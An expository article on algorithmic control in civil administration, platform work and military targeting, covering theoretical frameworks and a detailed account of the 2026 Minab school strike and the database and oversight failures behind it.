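# Algorithmic control of action in society and the military

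## What algorithmic control is

Algorithmic control is the use of software to steer what people or machines do. The software gathers data, compares it with a standard, and acts or advises on the difference. A tax office uses it to pick the returns that an inspector will open, a delivery company to offer a courier the next job, and armed forces to show an officer a list of possible targets. It also applies to machines. Garrett's *A World Run on Algorithms?* notes that electricity grids depend on software for fault detection and load balancing.

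In the tax office and the military headquarters, a person still makes the formal decision, but the software has already narrowed down which cases that person looks at and often set their order.

### The feedback loop

An algorithm is a set of steps for turning an input into an output. Garrett's simplest example is multiplication, where the same steps applied to the same two numbers always give the same result. Software consists of algorithms written in a form that a computer can execute, along with the data and settings they need. Social scientists tend to use the word "algorithm" more loosely. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) begin with the narrow sense, a formal description of a computational procedure, and then apply the word to the procedure, program and data together. The loose usage suits this subject because a procedure has to be carried out before it can affect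 anyone, for example by fining them.

The idea of control comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener set out in a 1948 book. A cybernetic system measures the current state of something and corrects it towards a set standard. It then measures the result and uses that information to make the next correction, a process called feedback. A thermostat works this way, and Ulbricht and Yeung describe regulation by software in the same terms. Someone sets a standard, the system monitors behaviour, and an intervention or sanction brings the behaviour into line.

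A speed camera is an example of algorithmic control (the figures here are invented). The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the police have set the camera to ignore speeds up to 55 km/h to allow for measurement error. Two sensors lie in the road 2 metres apart. A car crosses the second 0.12 seconds after the first, so the program divides 2 by 0.12 and gets about 16.7 metres per second, or 60 km/h. It compares this speed with the threshold of 55 km/h, the value above which the system flags a case or triggers an action. Because 60 is higher, the program stores a photograph, reads the number plate, looks up the registered keeper and issues a fine.

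The fine arrives days later, too late to slow the speeding car. It influences the driver's next journey, and other drivers who have heard about the camera, because they expect to be fined if they speed. The camera controls only what it measures, so a driver who brakes for the sensors and then accelerates still complies as far as the system can detect. The police chose the threshold of 55, which does not appear on the road sign. Gritsenko and Wood, whose work Ulbricht and Yeung summarise, compared three cases, including speeding. They argue that adding algorithms changes how people make and follow rules in practice, and with it their commitment to dealing with a common problem together.

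The same measurement can lead to corrections of very different strength. A roadside sign could display "60" to the driver. The system could send the photograph to an officer, who decides whether to issue a fine, or it could issue the fine itself. A speed limiter in the car would go further and cut the engine's power. Yeung's original 2017 account of algorithmic regulation distinguished recommendations from fully automated sanctions. Bellanova and de Goede, whose research Ulbricht and Yeung also review, place flagging between the two. They studied systems that screen airline bookings and international bank transfers for security agencies. A flag leads officers to single someone out for further scrutiny. People find this inconvenient and worrying, even though no official has yet decided anything or formally punished them.

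### Whose rules, and whose intention

"Algorithmic regulation" can mean governing by software or governing the software itself, and Ulbricht and Yeung chose the phrase partly because it covers both. Authorities govern drivers by software when the camera issues a fine, and legislators govern the software when a law requires regular calibration of the camera or gives drivers a right to see the photograph. Both can happen in a single system, because engineers may build a legal right into the program. Bellanova and de Goede are sceptical about how well this works. The security systems they examined had formal procedures for redress, but people had great difficulty contesting anything in practice.

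Definitions also differ on whether control must be intentional. Yeung's definition covers only deliberate attempts to manage risk or change behaviour for a goal specified beforehand. Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, prefer the broader word "governance", which includes unintended coordination as long as it follows some rule and is stable enough for people to form expectations.

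A navigation app has a standard (the shortest travel time), measures traffic, and advises each driver on a route. This routing is algorithmic control in the sense defined above. If thousands of drivers take the same advice, a quiet side street may fill with through traffic, and its residents have no setting they can change to prevent it. The crowding is a form of social ordering that the control produces, although neither the company nor the drivers planned it.

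Even deliberate systems can have unclear goals. Bellanova and de Goede object to Yeung's definition because security agencies often do not specify in advance what "securing" something means, and their aims shift as they use the system. This criticism seems fair, and it suggests looking for the standard in what a system compares and triggers, as well as in what its owners have announced.

### Rules, learned models and language models

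The comparison inside the loop can take several technical forms. One is a fixed rule that a programmer has written, such as "if the speed is above 55 km/h, issue a fine". The same input always gives the same answer, and anyone with access to the code can work out why.

A learned model is a formula whose numerical settings a computer has adjusted to fit past examples, such as old tax returns that inspectors marked as honest or fraudulent. No programmer wrote the resulting rule. It captures correlations in the examples, which may not be causal.

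Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then train it further to follow instructions. It can summarise a case file, draft an order or operate other programs. Its answer can change with the wording of the request, which makes the model harder to check than a formula that takes a few numbers.

Many systems combine these forms. For example, a learned model might score each tax return, and a fixed rule might then send every return that scores above a threshold to an inspector.

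Control by software is much older than machine learning, and its early versions ran on fixed rules. The US Air Force's SAGE system (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), which entered service in 1958, sent radar readings over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into aircraft tracks on a screen. Operators selected a track with a light gun, judged whether the aircraft was hostile and assigned a weapon to it. The computer then calculated an interception course and could transmit steering commands directly to suitably equipped aircraft. Office automation began at about the same time. The British catering company J. Lyons built its own computer, LEO, which calculated the value of its bakery output from 1951 and soon handled its payroll. Over the following decades, tax agencies turned their rules into code.

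### Command and control

SAGE's operators and computers shared a job that armed forces call command and control. The U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines command as the lawful authority that a commander holds over subordinates by rank or assignment. It belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters, and it carries responsibility. A commander may delegate authority but stays accountable for what others do with it. Control means regulating forces so that they carry out the mission as the commander intends. The Army treats command as more art than science and control as the reverse, because control depends on things a staff can measure, such as movement rates, supply consumption and the effects of weapons.

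The U.S. Marine Corps manual *MCDP 6 Command and Control*, which dates from 1996 and which the Corps still lists as current, distinguishes command from control somewhat differently. It treats command as the exercise of authority, and control as the information that flows back to the commander about the gap between the goal and the actual situation. The resemblance to the cybernetic loop is no coincidence, since an endnote on feedback refers the reader to Wiener's book. Australian doctrine from 2024, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), treats control as itself a limited kind of authority over part of what subordinate organisations do.

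In all three, a commander is responsible, and this matters more here than their differences. Below, command means the authority and responsibility to decide, and control means regulating how decisions are carried out.

Under these definitions, software cannot hold command, because it has no rank and no court can try it, but it can do much of the controlling. The Marine Corps gives the example of a guided missile in flight, which needs corrections so quick and precise that only computers can make them. The Corps reserves tactics and strategy for skilled, experienced people. That division of labour is thirty years old, and software now drafts plans as well as steering missiles. The Army's manual lists decision making as one of the four elements of command, alongside authority, responsibility and leadership. A commander could therefore keep the authority and responsibility while a machine does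 most of the deciding.

The loop also fits war less neatly than it fits a road, because an enemy reacts, hides and deceives, while a speed limit stays fixed. The U.S. Marine Corps calls it a delusion to think that commanders can be in control with any precision, and wants a looser kind of influence that leaves subordinates room for initiative. Many Western forces call their version of this approach mission command. The Marine Corps manual opens with a fictional battle in which a general returns to the command post after a day at the front and sees tidy symbols on the wall screen for enemy units, many of which have already ceased to be effective fighting forces. The general reflects that people who stay in a command post begin to confuse the map with reality, which in the loop's terms means that they correct for the measurement and lose track of the actual situation.

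### Advice, targeting and the human in the loop

A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. The simplest kind only displays information. Hepworth and colleagues describe a system that merges data from many sensors into one picture of the situation for commanders. It makes no recommendations, but it influences what they think and so may influence what they decide. Ulbricht and Yeung discuss two civilian examples, the United Nations platforms Haze Gazer and CycloMon, which map smoke pollution and cyclones. Neither platform makes or recommends decisions, so both lie outside Yeung's original definition. But people had to choose which data to include and how to combine them, and those choices can hide conflicts over values because they look like routine technical work.

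Hepworth and colleagues add that every piece of information a person considers might influence a decision. If influence were enough, a paper map would count as algorithmic control, so a useful account has to require more.

The stakes are highest in the targeting cycle, or kill chain, which runs from finding and identifying a target to approving, striking and assessing it. American forces often break it into six steps: find, fix (establish the location), track, target (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage and assess. The assessment informs the next search, so the cycle is a feedback loop, with the commander's objectives and the rules on the use of force as its standard. Software can be used at any step. In February 2026, artillery observers of the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii used a prototype command network to send a request for fire as digital data, which the U.S. Army's *Army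 launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* describes as the "first mile" of the digital kill chain. A strike on the wrong target can't be appealed the way a speeding fine can, so an error at an early step must be caught before the engagement.

Engineers and lawyers describe the human role in such systems by its position relative to the loop.

| Position | Speed camera | Weapon |
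|---|---|---|
| **In the loop:** a person must approve each action | An officer checks each photograph before a fine goes out | An officer approves each strike |
| **On the loop:** a person can only interrupt | Fines go out overnight unless an officer stops them | A ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles unless an operator halts it |
| **Out of the loop:** a person takes no part once the system is running | Fines go out without review | A munition selects and attacks a target after launch, with no link to an operator |

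The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition covers both the ship's gun and the munition, because neither needs approval to engage a target.

These labels identify who can act, but give much less information about who decides. Katzenbach and Ulbricht argue that a simple division into "in" and "out" of the loop does not hold up when researchers look closely at how people work with machines, and that organisations and social norms also constrain human choice. An officer who must approve 500 photographs in a shift and one who examines five, can send for the calibration record and has a supervisor who does not mind a rejection are both in the loop, although the second has more freedom to decide.

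The central question is when software that only advises comes to determine what is done. Formally, a person always makes the decision. In practice, the answer seems to depend on whether that person has other information, enough time, and the authority to refuse without being penalized. How the person handles the software's errors is better evidence than how often the two agree, since they may agree because both are right. Suppose the camera misreads a plate and the program prepares a fine for the wrong driver. The software has given advice if the reviewing officer would notice the mistake, but it has determined who is fined if the officer would sign that fine along with the other 499.

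## Concepts for analysing algorithmic control

Lawyers, computer scientists, sociologists and engineers have all developed concepts for analysing how software steers people, and these overlap more than their vocabularies suggest. A hypothetical delivery company illustrates the overlap. Its app offers jobs to couriers, who have 30 seconds to accept each one. The courier presses "arrived" at the restaurant, "collected" on receiving the food and "delivered" at the customer's door. The app calculates a score out of 100 from these times, the phone's location, the share of offers the courier accepts and the customers' star ratings. Couriers who score above 85 choose their shifts first, and the app suspends anyone who falls below 60.

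Nadia, a courier, has a score of 62. One evening a restaurant takes 25 minutes to cook an order. The food arrives late, the customer gives one star, and Nadia's score drops to 58. The app suspends her account without anyone at the company looking at the case.

### What constrains a courier

In *Code v2*, a book about law and the internet, Lessig (2006) identifies four regulators that limit what a person can do. Law limits it through the threat of punishment, social norms through stigma, the market through price, and architecture through physical constraints. Smokers, for example, are limited by the ban on smoking on aircraft, the custom of asking before lighting up in someone's car, the price of a packet, and the smell of a strong cigarette, which restricts where they can smoke it. Online, software serves as the architecture, and Lessig calls it code.

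Nadia's contract permits the suspension, so the law offers little help. Refusing jobs costs her money, and other couriers may think badly of someone who leaves food on a doorstep. Once the app has suspended her, it shows her no jobs to accept.

Code can prevent an action that the law would punish only afterwards. Lessig's example is Second Life, an online virtual world whose users could keep visitors off their land up to a height of 15 metres. A pilot who flies too low over a real house breaks the law and may be penalised. In Second Life nobody could break the 15-metre rule, because the software made the movement impossible. Lessig likens this to gravity, except that the rule reflects the choices and values of the people who wrote it.

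One regulator can also replace or change another. To stop thefts of car radios, a government could raise the penalty to life in prison, or manufacturers could program each radio to work in only one car. Lawmakers can also require a design change, as the US Congress did when it made manufacturers of digital audio recorders fit a chip that degrades copies of copies. To remedy Nadia's problem, a law could require the app to have a button for reporting a slow restaurant, or the company could pay couriers for waiting.

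Lessig also considers how easily people can leave. Users who dislike the code of one online space may move to another, but in some spaces they must abandon whatever they have built up, as Soviet citizens did when they emigrated. Nadia can join a rival app, but she probably can't take her old ratings with her.

The sociologist A. Aneesh coined the word "algocracy" while studying people in India who worked remotely for companies based abroad. In a talk on the website of the IEET, a think tank for technology ethics, the legal philosopher John Danaher explains that prices steer behaviour in a market, written rules in a bureaucracy, and programmed algorithms in an algocracy. A company whose app sets the order of a worker's tasks, for example, can do without a supervisor to tell her to hurry. Danaher also uses "algocracy" to mean "rule by algorithm", on the pattern of "democracy", to stress the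 authority that people now give to code. He worries that people will lose both their part in the systems that govern them and their understanding of those systems.

Much of this steering leaves the person free to refuse. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, describes software that guides decisions by shaping the information people see when they choose, to channel their attention. A nudge changes how options appear without forbidding any, and a hypernudge keeps adjusting to new data. The app might show Nadia the fee in large type and the distance in small type, and vary both according to which offers she has turned down.

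### Making the work recordable

A food delivery app needs a record that an order was late before it can lower a score. Agre's 1994 article *Surveillance and capture* contrasts two ways of thinking about how organisations obtain such information. People who worry about surveillance picture an eye watching life from outside, and their model is the secret police. Agre's alternative, capture, takes its metaphors from language. It describes how organisations rearrange an activity so that a computer can track it as it happens.

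Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divides capture into five stages and illustrates them with a library:

1. An analyst breaks the activity into basic things and actions, such as books, patrons, borrowing and returning.
2. The analyst writes a grammar of action, a set of rules that generates every permitted sequence of those actions.
3. The library gets people to act in ways that fit the grammar. A guard and a theft detector at the door ensure that books leave only after someone has checked them out.
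4. Staff put bar codes on the books and scan them at each loan and return.
5. The records pile up, and the library finds other uses for them, such as evaluating performance.

The delivery company's grammar of action is "offered, accepted, arrived, collected, delivered". It has no term for waiting while a restaurant cooks, so the system records the 25-minute wait as a late delivery by Nadia. An auditor who checked only the score's formula would find no error. Of these concepts, the grammar of action best explains how a correct calculation can produce an unfair result.

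With capture, the more structure a system imposes, the more it can do, but someone has to supply the structured information. Agre expects some people to balk at the effort, use the system superficially or fight over surveillance. Designers can avoid this by having the system guess the information from proxies. One experimental display used a camera to monitor the heads of passers-by and treated a glance at the screen as a sign of interest in the topic. Wrong guesses did little harm, but the display's designers noticed that people still wanted clearer cues for controlling it. Agre concludes that fallible cues become a problem as soon as the system's choices matter to the people concerned.

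### From measurement to sanction

Yeung's 2017 account of algorithmic regulation classifies systems by what they do with their records, with two options at each of three stages in the feedback loop. The standard can be fixed, or it can be adaptive, with the software changing it to pursue a wider goal. Monitoring can be reactive, using data about what has already happened, or predictive. The system can then enforce the standard automatically or recommend an action to a person. These options combine into eight types of system, and the delivery company could build any of them.

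| Standard and monitoring | Automatic enforcement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed, reactive** | The app suspends a courier whose score is below 60 | The app shows the low score to a manager, who decides |
| **Fixed, predictive** | The app forecasts a score below 60 next week and withholds jobs now | The app suggests that a manager phone the courier before the score falls |
| **Adaptive, reactive** | The app moves the cut-off each week to keep average delivery time at 30 minutes, then suspends everyone below it | The app lists the couriers below the moving cut-off for a manager |
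| **Adaptive, predictive** | The app moves the cut-off, forecasts who will miss it and withholds their jobs | The app moves the cut-off and gives a manager the forecast |

Nadia's suspension, like the speeding fine, is fixed, reactive and automatic. Small changes in design would alter her position a good deal. She knows which score is safe under a fixed cut-off, but an adaptive one would make the safe score depend partly on how fast everyone else rides. A predictive system would penalise her for lateness she might still have avoided.

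In *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation*, Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht rework Yeung's three components as representation, direction and intervention, and apply them to Uber drivers. "Representation" seems a better term than "information-gathering" for what happens to Nadia, because someone at the company chose to describe couriers by their speed, acceptance rate and star ratings.

In 2020, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, who study work and organisations, derived a similar sequence from how employers manage workers. Employers have long directed, evaluated and disciplined workers, and algorithms give them two ways to do each. They direct by restricting what workers can see or do and by recommending actions. They evaluate by recording behaviour and rating it, and they discipline by replacing some workers and rewarding others.

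The delivery app uses all six mechanisms. It hides the customer's address until the courier accepts (restricting) and highlights busy districts on a map (recommending). It logs times and locations (recording) and calculates the score (rating). It suspends Nadia and passes her jobs to someone else (replacing), and it gives couriers who score above 85 the first choice of shifts (rewarding). These mechanisms are probably the most practical checklist for inspecting a workplace app, since each corresponds to a feature an inspector can look for.

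### What remains for a person to do

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms have long had to decide which tasks to leave to the operator. In a 2000 paper, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each of these four functions to a different degree. The paper sets out a ten-level scale for automating decisions. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At higher levels, it narrows the options to a few, suggests one, carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, or gives the operator a limited time to veto it. At the highest, it decides and acts while ignoring the human.

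A single app can operate at several points on this scale. When the app offers a job, software analyses the options and suggests one, and Nadia decides. When it suspends her, software analyses, decides and acts, and the only human input is the buttons she pressed and the customer's star rating. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge each arrangement first by its effects on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, excessive trust and loss of skill. Designers would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

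In the IEET talk, Danaher proposes a similar scheme with four functions, which are sensing, processing, acting and learning. For each one, people may do the work alone (1), share it with software (2), supervise the software (3) or leave it to the software entirely (4). This gives 4⁴ = 256 possible systems. If engineers use software to help them revise the scoring formula, the code for Nadia's suspension is [2, 4, 4, 2]. Danaher concedes that "shared" is vague and that the code doesn't show whether the data are bad or biased. His scheme has the advantage of including learning, but it combines analysis and much of the deciding under "processing". Anyone who wants to know whether advice has turned into a decision needs to keep those two separate, as the engineers' version does.

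In *Algorithmic governance*, Katzenbach and Ulbricht classify systems by whether they are automated and whether they are transparent. A system in which a person decides is "autonomy-friendly" if it is transparent and "trust-based" if it is opaque. A system that acts automatically is "licensed" if it is transparent and "out-of-control" if it is opaque. Nadia's app is out-of-control unless the company publishes its formula, which would make it licensed. The classification is based on democratic reasoning, since people can challenge the values in a system only if they can see them, and can hold a professional to account only if one has made the decision.

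The grid is hard to apply because transparency depends on who is looking. Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia developed their own software for predicting crime. Katzenbach and Ulbricht class it as autonomy-friendly from the police's point of view, although the public cannot inspect it. The police argue that openness would let criminals game the system. A system's position on the other axis can also change in practice. Most predictive policing software only recommends, but some officers have complained that they have too little discretion over where to patrol. Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, give predictive policing as an example of governance "by" algorithms, in which platforms determine patrol allocations and people often just supervise. The two papers classify similar systems in opposite ways, perhaps because the first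 starts from formal powers and the second from what happens on patrol.

| Tool | What it brings out in Nadia's case | Where it agrees with another tool | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four regulators** | Contract, custom, pay and code all limit her | Like algocracy, it treats code as one source of order among several | How the app measures lateness |
| **Grammar of action** | The record has no entry for a slow restaurant | Like the six mechanisms, it treats recording as part of control | How heavily one late delivery counts |
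| **Algocracy** | The company needs no supervisor to give orders | Like the four regulators, it separates code from prices and written rules | Which part of the software caused the suspension |
| **Eight types** | A fixed cut-off, past data and automatic enforcement | Like the six mechanisms, it runs from measurement to sanction | Whether the data are fair |
| **Six mechanisms** | Recording, rating and replacing follow in quick succession | Like the eight types, it covers standards and sanctions | Control outside employment, such as tax inspection |
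| **Four functions** | Software analyses, decides and acts alone | Like the grid, it tracks what people still do | Who set the cut-off, and for whose benefit |
| **Transparency and automation grid** | Nobody reviews the case, and she cannot see the formula | Like the four functions, it separates advice from automatic action | Partial review and partial disclosure |

None of these tools can settle whether suspending couriers makes deliveries faster. That takes data on deliveries.

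### Does the technology determine the outcome?

Slogans such as "code is law" and "rule by algorithm" make software sound like an outside force that reshapes society by itself. Critics call this view technological determinism. *Algorithmic governance* finds it in several early accounts, including Lessig's and the publisher Tim O'Reilly's 2013 case for algorithmic regulation. O'Reilly emphasised how efficient automatic governance could be. The writer Evgeny Morozov objected that delegating disputed questions to technology takes the politics out of them.

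Most researchers in the field now answer the charge of technological determinism by saying that economic, cultural and political conditions influence both the design and use of algorithms, and they study software where people work with it. The charge fits Lessig's slogan, "code is law", better than his book, in which he insists that programmers choose the code and that legislators can change it. Agre expects people to resist.

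Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, examined thirty uses of AI by federal, state and local authorities. The New York State Department of Labor uses risk scores to suspend or deny unemployment payments when it suspects fraud. Los Angeles County uses them to find households that may soon lose their homes and offer them help. These similar techniques serve opposite purposes, which is good evidence that the technique alone does not determine the outcome. Dedyaev also finds that neither money nor policy area is enough to explain it. The study does not show how much the technique contributes, because Dedyaev looked for recurring patterns and did not draw a representative sample.

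The reply to determinism can be overstated. The company could rewrite its app tomorrow, but Nadia effectively cannot negotiate the rule on the evening of the suspension. Such choices may also become harder to reverse over time. Katzenbach and Ulbricht expect that people will come to take these systems for granted, as they do most infrastructure.

### From couriers to soldiers

An armed force already has ranks, orders and the lawful power to punish disobedience. Suppose a brigade's software plans routes for supply trucks and an officer approves the plan. Lessig's four regulators all still apply to the driver, but pay matters less from day to day, the unit's norms matter more, and a court can punish refusal of a lawful order. The driver also cannot switch to a competitor.

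The software may therefore need no restrictive code. Once the officer adopts its recommendation, the route becomes an order backed by military law. The driver may be unable to tell whether the officer or the program chose the route, but has to follow it either way. A hypernudge that affects one officer can thus bind everyone under that officer's command. Aneesh's contrast between bureaucracy and algocracy is less helpful here than knowing which rank receives the software's output, since the army keeps its hierarchy and puts software inside it.

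Agre's grammar of action fits military life well, because armed forces had drill and standard message formats long before computers. An observer who calls for artillery fire states who is calling, where the target is and what it is, among other facts, in a set order, so the request is easy to turn into digital data. The enemy, however, does not follow such a grammar. Armed forces must therefore rely on proxies, such as treating the location of a phone as the location of its owner. Agre thought this kind of proxy reasonable when errors do little harm, but in targeting an error can kill someone. This is probably the greatest difference between controlling one's own people and finding an opponent.

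Restricting, recommending, recording and rating, four of the mechanisms described by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, transfer easily to the military. Replacing and rewarding are harder to apply there because regulations govern dismissal and pay largely depends on rank. Yeung's eight types can still describe a weapon system, but the last stage of the loop changes its meaning, because a lethal strike cannot alter its target's future conduct in the way a fine is meant to alter a driver's.

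The engineers' four functions need the least adaptation, since the targeting cycle already separates finding, deciding and engaging. But their model describes one operator and one machine. In a headquarters, one officer may gather the information, another analyse it and a third approve the strike, so anyone using the model has to apply it separately to each officer and to the handovers between them.

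It also leaves open who must answer for the result. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which discusses states in general, disputes the idea that a person's formal presence is enough for accountability. It argues that a human must remain answerable for some decisions, however capable the software becomes. An army can add a further reason, since commanders cannot delegate the responsibility that comes with command.

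In a military setting, transparency to the enemy needs to be assessed separately from transparency to the army's own officers. An army has good reason to hide its software from the enemy, but that does not justify preventing the officer who must approve a recommendation from seeing how it arose.

### Support or control

Dedyaev sorts the thirty American cases into "AI for control" and "AI for support". Control covers detecting violations, monitoring behaviour, imposing sanctions or restricting access, and automating coercive decisions. Support covers widening access to services, preventing social or economic risks, reducing paperwork and informing decisions that carry no direct sanction. "Control" here is narrower than steering in general, so a navigation app would count as support. If a system does both, Dedyaev classifies it by the function with the most direct consequences for the people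 affected.

He concludes that federal agencies clearly lean towards control and cities towards support. The result for cities is convincing within his sample, with eight of ten cases in the support group. The federal count is much closer, with five cases of control, four of support and one mixed. The five control cases include the Postal Service's software for sorting mail and finding lost parcels, which few people would call coercive.

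Some cases are hard to classify. The US Patent and Trademark Office is testing a program that searches earlier documents and gives applicants a list of the ten most relevant before an examiner looks at the application. Dedyaev lists the program under support in his table but calls it a grey area in his discussion, because the ranking influences which arguments applicants think are open to them. An applicant may withdraw after reading the list, before any official has refused the application.

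The mixed federal case is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, through which the US Defense Department buys computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The military uses it to run tools for planning, logistics and battlefield coordination. Officially, it supports decisions under human oversight. Dedyaev argues that fast processing, shorter decision cycles and close integration with the chain of command let the software's output shape which options commanders have, so that advice becomes control in practice.

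This is plausible, and it matches the engineers' scale, on which narrowing the options already counts as a degree of automation. But Dedyaev does not describe any particular decision that the cloud changed, and the claim should be about individual programs rather than a whole shared computing service. The same servers may run one program that forecasts fuel needs and another that ranks targets. Whether either program has begun to control its users depends on which options it removes.

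## How people and places become records that software can act on

Software that picks out a tax return or a target reads a record of the taxpayer or the building and never examines either directly. Somebody made that record earlier, often for a different purpose. A person or sensor observes something, someone assigns it to a category, and a database stores the entry. The entry may then be linked to others, and later an official or a program treats it as a fact.

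Suppose a council inspector visits a brick building in 2012, sees printing presses, picks "industrial" from a menu and saves the entry under the building's reference number. Years later, the fire service buys software that uses the council's register to determine how many crews to send to an alarm at night. It sends one crew to industrial buildings because few people are inside them at that hour.

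The inspector may have picked the wrong category, or found none that fit if the printer lived above the presses. Even a correct entry can go out of date. If a developer turns the building into forty flats in 2016 and nobody updates the register, the entry becomes wrong. This kind of error is harder to find than an inspector's mistake, because an audit of her work would find that she did it properly, so somebody has to look at the building again.

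The electricity company has records of forty meters at the address, but it files them under its own customer numbers, and nobody has connected the two databases. To connect databases that share no common number, a program has to match entries by name, address or date of birth, and it may attach one person's debts to somebody else. A resident who learns of the error may be unable to get it corrected, because the clerk in the council tax office can update the tax list but isn't allowed to edit the register.

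When a dispatcher's screen lists a place as "industrial", it usually leaves out the date of the inspector's visit and any doubts the inspector had. Showing the date would help only a dispatcher who has time to question an old entry and the authority to send more crews.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. American forces were attacking the Revolutionary Guards naval base beside the school that day, and the school's building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

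Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the two lowest. Minab's prosecutor listed 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, puts the toll at 165 or more, and Iranian officials had spoken of at least 175 by the time of the New York Times report. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, from Iranian state media. The prosecutor's and the UN mission's counts differ by only one, so a toll of just under 160 seems the best supported.

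The building had once been military, so the original entry in the American records was probably correct. The New York Times and the Washington Post (whose article also ran in The Inquirer, 2026) used satellite images to date the later changes at the site. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American reporting, also describes the 2018 images and an analyst's actions in 2019.

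| When | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| **2013–2016** | A new barrier separates the building from the base, and it gets its own entrances | Military facility |
| **2017–2018** | A play area, bright walls and a football pitch are visible from above | Military facility |
| **2019** | The building is a school | An analyst notes the changes in a separate system; the target database still lists a military facility |
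| **2022** | More walls cut off a neighbouring building, now a clinic | Military facility |
| **28 February 2026** | Children are in class | Military facility, due for attack on the first day |

Bloomberg examined these records in a June 2026 article, which the Los Angeles Times ran and The Decoder summarises in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst wrote the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the MIDB, the database from which the military develops its targets. The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

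The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the MIDB. According to The New York Times, the agency passed the school building to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code that marked it as a military target, and officers there produced the coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old entries against recent satellite images. But a former senior defence official said in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that a target already in the database may get no further review until someone considers striking it. The check can therefore come when staff have the least time for it. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

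*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who say that human reviewers make a last check of each target in the final day or two. If they notice an anomaly, they ask for image-analysis software to compare satellite pictures in detail. This more thorough check therefore depends on a reviewer already being suspicious, and one who has not compared a current image with an older one has little reason to be. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison before the school strike, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

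Cohen's sources said that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

### Human error or reliance on AI

The first accounts of the cause blamed human error. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, but officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that they saw the mistake as a common kind in wartime. The newspaper cited the 1999 Kosovo war, when an American strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA supplied wrong targeting data based on old maps. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

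A week later, Albergotti went further and argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) placed Minab in a series of such mistakes, including a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is the fullest retelling in English. It appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline overstates the article's findings, which list reliance on AI as one of three failures. Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that combines intelligence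 and supports targeting, to flag stale or inconsistent information. The platform had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The other two failures were outdated intelligence and the loss of staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and none reviewed the site.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports from the same investigation that Maven recommended the school site, among others, for attack on the first day. Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

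The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People classified the building and failed to update its entry. None of these reports describes software misidentifying a school as a naval base from an image, although *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) notes that public debate has mostly been about whether this happened. The September findings concern why nobody later caught the old entry. According to those findings, some staff trusted the platform to perform a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform, much as the planners in 1999 trusted the CIA.

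It is harder to say how much this trust contributed. If commanders overrode explicit warnings about old intelligence, they might have overridden a warning from Maven too, which weakens the case against the software. But a platform that builds target lists in minutes lets commanders plan far more strikes than staff can check, even though the commanders chose the pace. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. His account seems the most plausible explanation of Minab, but the evidence that staff relied too heavily on Maven comes from anonymous officials.

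### The unreleased inquiry and Central Command's changes

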